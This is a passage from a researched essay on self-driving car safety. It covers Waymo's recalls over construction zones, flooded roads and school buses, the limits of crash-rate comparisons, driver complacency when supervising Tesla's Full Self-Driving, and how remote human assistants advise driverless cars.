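Waymo said this happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. A person paying attention would seldom make the second error. Drivers know that people may be on foot in a coned-off lane, so they do not treat it as free space.

A self-driving car can fail to respond to hazards that are obvious to its passenger. Elliot Slade was in a Waymo in May when it drove through a construction zone with police in pursuit. Slade told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up" (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Slade understood the situation, which the software either missed or ignored, but was in no position to drive.

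Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It installed new software between 16 and 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered one. Cars began to return to freeways on 25 June. Holt (2026) reported the return in late July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

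The fix did not solve the problem. Waymo's next filing lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, Waymo narrowed the conditions under which its cars could drive on freeways, to keep them away from closures. Three more cars drove into a zone marked with cones on 9 November, according to the filing as reported in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

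California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets as well, and on 19 November it filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The cars were still off freeways on 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026), and Rivers reported the same day that Waymo had no permanent fix. The department has set no date for their return and first wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

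None of the 11 incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury. Nobody outside the company can work out a failure rate, because it is unclear how many closures the cars passed correctly in the same weeks. But closed lanes are familiar to anyone who uses freeways, and the fault returned after an update meant specifically to fix it. This suggests that Waymo had fixed the problem only for particular arrangements of cones, signs and works vehicles, and many other arrangements are possible.

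### Police who direct traffic

The day after the Burlingame incident, highway patrol cars were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, which means driving slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them, usually because something is blocking the road ahead. A Waymo tried to get past and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

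Drivers usually overtake a slow vehicle when the road beside it is open. But if they saw a police car weaving with its lights on and a whole line of traffic hanging back, they would probably guess from general understanding, without local knowledge, that overtaking was a bad idea, even if they had never heard of a traffic break.

A collision in May closely resembled the case of the officer in the junction, except that this officer wanted the car to stop. According to Tiền Phong, the Waymo recognised the signal and stopped at the line, but vehicles crossing the junction then hid the officer from its sensors. Once the space in front was clear, the car set off without permission and hit a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that the software did not reliably keep following an instruction while the person who gave it was out of sight.

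A human driver would have remembered the officer. The car had already read a gesture, which looks like the hard part, so a test that only checked whether it stopped for an officer would have missed the fault. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November. Waymo knows of no other collision with this cause, but the update is too recent for its record to show much.

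### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) links the recall to an accident in San Antonio in which floodwater washed a car off the road.

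Floodwater that can move a car is dangerous at any speed, so slowing down is not enough. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, and a reasonable compromise when a program cannot reliably estimate the water's depth and there is reason not to stop on a fast road. A person would look for a current, kerbs and lane markings hidden by the water, or other drivers turning round. A resident might also know that the dip floods after every storm.

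People misjudge floods too, and many drown in their cars as a result, so this is a weaker example than the cones of people doing better than the software. But the software detected that the water might be too deep and continued, whereas a careful person with the same suspicion would have stopped.

Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could drive, without changing how their software assessed water on the road. From 20 April, the company used weather controls and altered maps to keep the cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. These limits were not enough, and in May Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas after cars entered flooded streets, CBS News reports. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem. It would take another season of storms to establish whether the software now assesses water better or the cars simply encounter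 less of it.

Waymo's temporary remedy still relied on local knowledge, but applied it in advance through the map. This works for a known low crossing and a forecast storm, but not for a burst water main.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and wait until its red lights go off and its stop arm folds back. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus and drove away along its left side. On the way, it passed close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

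In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced many of these failures to a conflict between two sensible rules, one to wait for school buses and the other to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to let the bus proceed. The rule against blocking buses was already in the software before the release and had caused no known failures of this kind.

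A person knows to stop for a school bus from its lights, its stop arm and the children. A driver also understands why the law exists, so they would hardly think to help the bus by driving past it while children were boarding.

Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The company said it believed the cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

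In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the November 2025 update, so the update did not end the problem. It could still have greatly reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the period since then is much longer, with more cars on the road. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, though violations that nobody catches don't lead to citations.

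Human drivers are a poor standard here, because understanding a situation better than software does not guarantee that they behave better in it. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it a mistaken answer. The NTSB counted five other vehicles that passed the same bus, and the Waymo had been the first to stop. A person who knows what a stop arm means may still be late for work or looking at a phone.

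All self-driving cars with the same software release share its faults, so seven of them could enter roadworks on the same day. A human driver who ignores a school bus's stop arm endangers the children at one stop, and the next driver makes a separate decision. Shared software also lets the company correct thousands of cars within two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers.

### Safer on average, worse in places

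Despite these failures, the overall record is good. Potter reports that Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injury. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn. The fleet has roughly doubled since then, but even at that pace the cars would have passed 200 million miles by November 2026.

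The method behind such percentages is simple in outline:

reduction = 1 − (software's crashes per mile / human drivers' crashes per mile)

A reduction of 82 per cent means the software has 18 injury crashes for every 100 that people would have over the same distance. Choosing the human rate is the difficult part. It has to come from similar roads, since a mile of city street has more junctions and pedestrians than a mile of freeway. Human rates usually come from police records, which omit many minor crashes, so analysts either correct for the missing ones or compare only crashes serious enough for the police to record.

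The claims are the company's own, though some outside evidence is consistent with them. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* describes the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but only because there were more cars. The analysis supports the trend but doesn't measure the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

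Waymo chooses when and where its cars drive, which weakens the comparison. After the flood in April it withdrew them from risky roads in bad weather, and since November it has kept them off freeways. People still drive in those conditions, and their crashes count in the human rate unless the analysis removes them. The human average also includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. That average is a fair standard for judging whether driverless taxis make the streets safer than they are today, but too easy a standard for deciding whether a sober, trained person should take over at the roadworks.

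Deaths are too rare to compare with much confidence. American roads have roughly one death for every 100 million miles of driving, so a fleet that has driven a little over 200 million miles would be expected to have two or three if it were as dangerous as human drivers. Chance alone can easily change a count that small by one or two.

The crash rate counts only crashes, which is its most important limitation for deciding who should have the final say. The 11 entries into closed lanes in October and November and the 24 school bus violations in Austin injured no one, so they did not change the rate. Some of them came close to causing harm. In one Austin case, Reuters reports, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Near misses like this are a warning of what will happen over many more miles, and regulators have good reason to act on them before the crash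 figures change.

Even a perfect measure of crashes would not show who should decide in an unusual situation. Suppose that over 100 million miles human drivers have 400 injury crashes, four of them in unusual situations such as roadworks and floods. Over the same distance the software has 72, which is 82 per cent fewer. The table shows two ways those 72 crashes could be divided between ordinary and unusual situations, and what would happen if an average human driver took over only in the unusual ones.

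| | Software's crashes in ordinary driving | Software's crashes in unusual situations | Total if a person takes over in unusual situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software worse than people in unusual situations | 52 | 20 | 56 |
| Software better than people in unusual situations | 71 | 1 | 75 |

In the first row, the software has five times as many crashes as people do in unusual situations, and handing those situations to a person prevents 16 crashes. In the second row, the same handover causes three more crashes. The overall reduction is 82 per cent in both rows, so a company or regulator cannot use it to work out which row they are in. They need the crash and violation rates for each kind of situation, and how often people fail in the same situation. Waymo at least made the right kind of comparison when it claimed to beat human drivers around school buses.

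If a city had to choose between only driverless taxis and only human drivers, the average would be enough to decide, because 72 injury crashes would be far better than 400 in either row. But Waymo's cities have other options. California has closed the freeways to the driverless taxis and let them continue on ordinary streets, where they make most of their trips. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

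## Does a driver who supervises the car catch its mistakes?

Trained test drivers often correct the software's mistakes. Ordinary owners are less dependable, because people tend to look away more as they get used to a system they rarely have to correct. Nobody outside the carmakers knows how many mistakes owners catch, since there is no crash to report when a driver takes over in time.

### How far the car travels during a takeover

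Suppose a car is steering itself along a freeway at 30 metres a second (about 67 mph), and a row of cones closes its lane ahead. To take over, the driver has to notice the cones, realise the car will not avoid them, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and act.

A driver who supervises the car takes longer to understand a situation than someone driving by hand, who knows whether they have started to brake. A supervisor who sees traffic cones ahead has to guess whether the software has detected them too, and waiting to find out uses up the time they have to act.

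If t is the time before the brakes come on, v the speed and a the rate of braking, the car stops after

distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Hard braking on a dry road slows a car at about 7.5 metres per second squared, so stopping from 30 metres a second takes 60 metres. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking and stops after 105. A driver who needs three seconds travels 90 metres before braking. If the cones are 105 metres away, that driver has only 15 metres left to brake and reaches them at 26 metres a second, or 58 mph.

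People new to Tesla's Autopilot took about three seconds on average to respond to a reminder to pay attention, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They usually just nudged the steering wheel, which required no understanding of the traffic.

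Drivers take longer to start watching the road normally again. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) cites on-road research in which drivers' attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to its usual level. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 450 metres in 15 seconds. The paper also cites an analysis of 129 studies, in which people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device, and when the warning combined a visual signal with sound or vibration.

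### When the car does not ask

Most of this research measures reaction time from the moment the car requests a takeover, but a supervising driver often gets no request. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, that mistake won't trigger a warning, and how quickly the driver reacts depends on when they next look up. US regulators say that many Tesla drivers in accidents reported getting no warning before the car behaved erratically (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*).

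Bazilinskyy and colleagues observed eight professional driving assessors in Dutch traffic jams. Each sat at a dummy steering wheel in the back of a car that seemed to drive itself, while a hidden driver in front controlled it. The assessors received 84 requests to take over. They also took over 43 times without being asked, often because they saw a problem developing.

These assessors kept checking their mirrors and the space around the car even when the system was on. But they were experts, the researchers had told them to monitor the system, and they had to describe their thoughts aloud to someone sitting beside them. The sessions averaged little more than an hour. The experiment shows that skilled people can supervise well under those conditions, which are very different from a routine commute.

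The design of the car also affects whether drivers act early. Some systems switch off as soon as the driver steers, while others keep working after the driver adjusts the steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to systems that switch off are less willing to steer, or even put their hands on the wheel, in tricky situations.

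### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. An operator who has to step in when something goes wrong has had little recent practice doing the job by hand. Bainbridge also cited research in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. Bainbridge therefore argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

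Automation complacency is the loss of attention in people who watch a system that is usually right. To see how it can cancel an improvement in the software, let D be the number of mistakes per million miles that would cause a crash if nobody intervened, and h, as before, the share that the person corrects. The number of crashes per million miles is then

C = D × (1 − h)

Suppose an early version of the software makes 20 such mistakes and drivers catch 99 per cent of them, which leaves 0.2 crashes. A later version makes only five, but drivers have relaxed and catch 90 per cent, which leaves 0.5. The crash rate has more than doubled even though the software makes fewer mistakes. The new version would be safer only if drivers still caught more than 96 per cent. Recruiters who relax when their software improves have the same problem.

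IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how attention changes over a month. They lent 29 people a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed on highways while the driver keeps their hands on the wheel. Three groups of volunteers used different versions of the software. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unaided. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted for over 30 per cent of the time throughout.

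In a companion study, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. The car warned them to pay attention 3,858 times, or roughly once every three miles. About half of these warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so a warning did not necessarily mean the driver had stopped watching. By the fourth week, initial reminders were 26 per cent more frequent, while warnings that escalated were 64 per cent less frequent.

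Around the time of each reminder, the drivers looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. They had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel, so someone who looked only at the escalated warnings would wrongly conclude that they had become more attentive.

The Tesla in that study detected attention only through the steering wheel. Digital Trends reports that since 2024, Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. Nudging the wheel is less likely to work with a camera, but Tesla's manual warns that camera monitoring does not work in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that many vehicles, not just Teslas, do not adequately check whether the driver is watching the road.

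### Crash records of cars that help with steering

If a person and a partly automated car together drove much better than a person alone, cars with partial automation should crash less. IIHS (2024) found little evidence of this in US police and insurance records for Nissan and BMW cars. Collision warnings and automatic emergency braking reduced crashes, but partial automation did not clearly reduce them further.

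Crash figures for the Nissan Rogue do not clearly show that partial automation prevents crashes. Rogues with collision warnings, automatic braking and adaptive cruise control had 54 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without these features, and Rogues that could also keep themselves centred in the lane had 62 per cent fewer. But the apparent benefit of partial automation was the same on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use it. The cars with the system were also more likely to have better headlights, which probably explains part of the difference.

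The cars were five to 11 years old, so the records are weak evidence about newer software. They also did not show whether the system was on at the time of a crash. They are still a reason not to assume that a person who supervises a car's steering is safer than one who steers with automatic braking as a backup.

### Mistakes that trained drivers caught

Most newer evidence concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that can follow a route on city streets and freeways. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval, contains something close to a record of successful interventions. Between June and November 2025, trained drivers repeatedly supervised FSD on difficult routes in six European cities. Tesla divided the routes into tests, such as a roundabout or a pedestrian crossing, and marked a test as failed if the driver had to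 intervene to keep the car safe or within the law.

Drivers intervened in 2,267 of 233,021 tests, or about 1 per cent. That is a good pass rate, but each drive included many tests. Tesla made 611 drives, typically of about an hour, with an average of 3.7 failed tests per drive. Some interventions may count twice, for instance at a junction with traffic lights. Tesla also chose hard routes, so an owner on an ordinary journey would presumably intervene less often.

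The tests show that people correct real mistakes, but not how many crashes they prevent. Traffic lights accounted for 846 failures, and running a red light can kill someone. Another 95 involved bus lanes, where a mistake usually leads to a fine at most. Tesla recorded no safety-critical events during the tests.

Tesla's trained drivers also covered almost a million miles in Europe without a collision that Tesla blamed on FSD. North American owners using FSD had 1,535 recorded collisions, large and small, in 1.9 billion miles, or 0.8 per million. At that rate, drivers would have about a 45 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a collision, so the European record does not show that trained drivers supervise better than owners.

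Test drivers are probably better than owners at catching the car's mistakes, because watching the car is their job, they know which situations are difficult for the software, and an employer can limit their shifts and check on them. Owners buy the system partly to make driving easier. Even so, test drivers can become complacent. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its test driver was looking at a phone, and the NTSB criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency.

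Tesla argues that owners stay alert too. The driver monitor had issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5 per cent of 513 million FSD lane changes in North America. On highways, it detected 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 miles with FSD, compared with 1.34 in manual driving. FSD may well make driving less tiring. But the lane-change figure includes only lapses that triggered a warning, and the IIHS study found that drivers learn to look away without letting warnings escalate.

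### Tesla's own crash figures

Tesla's most useful comparison is between its own cars in North America from January to October 2025. The table gives major collisions per million miles, where "major" means that an airbag or similar restraint deployed. The cars driven by hand had safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Type of road | FSD with a supervising driver | Driven by hand | Difference |
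|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Main through road | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Busy urban street | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

Across all roads, the rate of major collisions was 61 per cent lower with FSD than when people drove by hand. However, owners used FSD more on highways, where major collisions are rarest. If they had used it on the same mix of roads as people driving by hand, the rate would have been 48 per cent lower.

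Part of the remaining gap may come from when people choose to use FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the scene. If an owner switches FSD off before a snowstorm, the most dangerous miles count as miles driven without it. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a review of this kind of software, adds that early users may be more attentive than later ones and suggests comparing FSD with modern Teslas rather than with the average car.

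Tesla's more recent European figures, which EVWire reports, have the same weakness. Owners had no highway collisions in 26 million miles with FSD between April and July 2026. At the rate for Teslas driven by hand, they would have had between eight and nine. Chance probably doesn't explain a difference that large, but easier conditions could account for some of it.

Tesla's safety page claims one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, according to Electrek. FSD looks eight times as safe by those figures, but about twice as safe when the comparison is between Teslas and adjusted for the type of road.

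Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that none of the headline claims hold up. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object that Tesla compares its own airbag-deployment crashes with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla. Tesla replies that the towing data are the closest match in severity and that the limitations could raise or lower the national estimate. Tesla is right that the comparison within its own fleet is the most direct.

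The senators also object to how Tesla assigns crashes. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on within five seconds before the crash, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from a swerving car and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts it as a manual driving crash.

Even without these problems, the figures would measure the driver and the software together. Adjusted for road type, FSD has about 0.26 major collisions per million miles, compared with 0.51 for Teslas driven by hand. Suppose, for simplicity, that every FSD collision is a software mistake that the driver missed. If drivers catch half of the dangerous mistakes, the software alone would have 0.52 collisions per million miles, about the same as a Tesla driven by hand. If they catch 90 per cent, it would have 2.6, about five times as many. The crash record is the same in both cases, so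 it can't be used to work out how much the driver contributes.

### Investigations without mileage

NHTSA has opened several investigations into Tesla's driver assistance. The first in the table concerns Autopilot, an older and simpler product than FSD.

| Subject | Opened | Vehicles covered | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and stopped emergency vehicles | August 2021 | 765,000 | 11 crashes at the start |
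| FSD in fog, glare and dust | October 2024 | 2.4 million, later 3.2 million | 4 crashes at the start, later 9, one of them fatal |
| FSD and traffic laws | October 2025 | 2.88 million | 58 reports at the start, later 62 |

Most of these figures come from Digital Trends. The vehicle counts cover every car with the feature, not just cars that malfunctioned. The Autopilot investigation led Tesla to recall about two million vehicles in December 2023 and strengthen their warnings, but four months later NHTSA began to examine whether the recall was enough.

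In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation into poor visibility to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it has found signs of a significant problem. FSD is supposed to warn the driver when its cameras cannot see well. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that regulators found crashes in which the warning came too late, and others in which the software never detected the vehicle ahead or lost track of it. In such cases, a driver who relies on the warning may not take over in time.

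The investigation into traffic laws concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. The 58 initial reports included 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Most of the reports involved no crash, and in some of those cases the driver may have intervened in time. In one case outside this count, a driver said that FSD failed to slow for a moving train at a foggy railway crossing and that he swerved at the last moment. Most drivers who catch a mistake probably don't report it.

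Nobody can turn these counts into crash rates, because NHTSA does not require companies to report how many miles their systems drive. Tesla publishes its own mileage, but outsiders cannot match it to the reported crashes by road, weather and software version. According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crash reports as confidential business information. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents in the visibility investigation were blacked out or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

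In October 2025, a Tesla with driver assistance on stopped in a live freeway lane in Florida, and another did the same in Arizona. Another vehicle hit each car from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) says that Tesla redacted the description of events and the software version in both reports. The software may have stopped for something that wasn't there, which would point to faulty software. It may also have stopped because the driver was not responding, as Tesla designs FSD to do, which would point to a driver who was not supervising. The public record does not settle which explanation is right. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further cases with heavily redacted records.

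### A sleeping driver and a pressed accelerator

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* tells owners that FSD needs "a fully attentive driver who is ready to take immediate action at all times". It lists construction zones, debris and merging traffic among the situations that may need intervention, and warns that the car can swerve suddenly even when conditions look normal. The driver must therefore watch constantly for something that hardly ever happens, which Bainbridge thought people could not keep doing. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, made this instruction less clear in December 2025, when he told someone who asked that drivers could text while using FSD, depending on the surrounding traffic.

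Late on 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, at freeway speed. Police had blocked four lanes with flares and cones after a fatal accident. The Tesla hit a patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. Its driver told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

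Digital Trends reports that investigators have not independently confirmed that FSD was on. The police have not released the car's model or software version. If the driver's account is accurate, the software failed at a closed lane, as Waymo's did, and the driver monitor failed to wake him or stop the car in time. The driver formally had the final say but never began to take over.

The driver's input was the problem in a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. A Tesla with FSD on was on a residential street with a 30 mph limit when the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car went straight on where the street ended, hit a house at more than 70 mph and killed a person inside.

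The driver said he had passed out, and nobody touched the brake in the final minutes, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. If he was unconscious, his foot on the accelerator overrode the system without his deciding to. Software could block such an input on a residential street, but it would then sometimes block a driver who needed to accelerate out of danger. Unless designers limit the driver's final say, the car will act on harmful inputs as well as good ones.

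### Two routes to a driverless car

Tesla sells supervised driving to the public and uses the experience to develop driverless cars. According to Electrek, Musk said in January 2026 that safe driving without supervision would take about 10 billion miles of data, up from the six billion he had suggested earlier. The argument for this route is that a large fleet encounters rare events sooner. Owners drove about 44 million miles a week with FSD in 2025, roughly 20 times as far as Waymo's cars. If a kind of event happens once in a billion miles on average, a fleet has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of driving 10 billion miles without encountering it.

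But meeting a rare event is useful only if the company learns what the car should have done, which a driver's correction can show. If the driver is looking at a phone, the company learns nothing unless the car crashes, so complacency makes supervised miles less informative as well as less safe.

In the early 2010s, Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, lent employees cars that drove themselves on freeways under the employees' supervision. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that cameras had recorded people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. Google abandoned the feature because people who had lost track of the road could not easily take over. Waymo still uses trained test drivers to supervise its cars, so its objection is to making ordinary customers do that job.

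Waymo's results support its choice. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. IIHS could calculate these rates because Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage.

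Waymo's 68 per cent and FSD's 48 per cent can't be compared to decide which approach is safer, because Waymo's figure is relative to all human drivers, including those in old cars, while FSD's is relative to people driving modern Teslas. The figures also cover different crashes and roads. Waymo's success doesn't prove that supervised driving leads to more deaths either. If FSD and its drivers do crash less than the same people driving by hand, Tesla's approach may be preventing injuries while it gathers data.

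That record may not carry over to cars without drivers. In an early warning sign, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla's figure for an average driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because companies have to report scrapes that most drivers never would. Many of the cars also had an employee on board to monitor them, so this wasn't a clean test of driverless operation.

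On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The service is a cleaner test of the software than supervised driving because nobody can take over, so every mistake the software makes will count against it alone. But outsiders will be able to calculate a crash rate only if Tesla also publishes the miles the cars drive.

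## Does advice from a remote human assistant fill the gap?

A driverless car can send a question to a remote human assistant. This works if the software detects a situation it may not handle correctly, an assistant is free to answer, and the cameras show what the assistant needs to see. Between December 2025 and March 2026, a remote assistant in Michigan gave a Waymo the wrong answer, hundreds of requests overwhelmed the assistants during a blackout, and a police officer had to climb into a Waymo that was blocking an ambulance.

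### From a question to an answer

In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey that Aurora's remote assistants are like the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's assistants see a car only after it sends a request.

When a car cannot work out which lane a crooked row of cones closes, it slows or stops and sends a request to an available assistant who has passed a test on that type of problem. The assistant sees the camera pictures and a 3D model of what the software has detected. The assistant may reply with a simple answer, an instruction to use a particular lane or a suggested path.

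The software compares the advice with what the car's sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist is about to cross its path. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, assistants answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software resolves most requests for help before the assistant replies.

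Motional's cars also send the assistant a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. If advice doesn't solve the problem, the company may send someone to the car. An Aurora truck that gets no answer is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

### Why remote driving has to be slow

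Tesla's assistants can do more than advise. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its destination or reboot it. As a last resort they can drive it themselves at up to 10 mph, but only if it is stopped or nearly stopped when they take control. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

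Remote driving is risky at higher speeds because of the communication delay. If the picture takes a quarter of a second to reach the driver and the driver's command takes another quarter to reach the car, a car at 35 mph travels about eight metres in that time, even if the driver reacts instantly. At 10 mph it travels about two. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on the delay for remote advice.

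The companies' replies to Markey give these figures.

| Company | Where its assistants work | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Can they drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
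| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | No |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | No |

Delays this short hardly matter for advice to a stopped car, because the cones will still be there half a second later. Assistants take much longer than that to understand the scene. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, estimates that someone who joins in the middle of an emergency may need 45 seconds or a minute. Waymo's average of a few seconds is plausible for simple questions, but it is weak evidence of how long assistants need when their judgement would be most valuable.

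In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars made more than 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant. That is manageable if most trips need no help and the requests for help don't all come at once.

### The wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has no central divider, so drivers in both directions had to stop. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

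Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car drove by in the lane to the Waymo's right. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

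The software had stopped correctly and sent a sensible question, but the remote assistant's answer led it to break the law. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary findings don't explain why the assistant said no, so what follows is partly guesswork.

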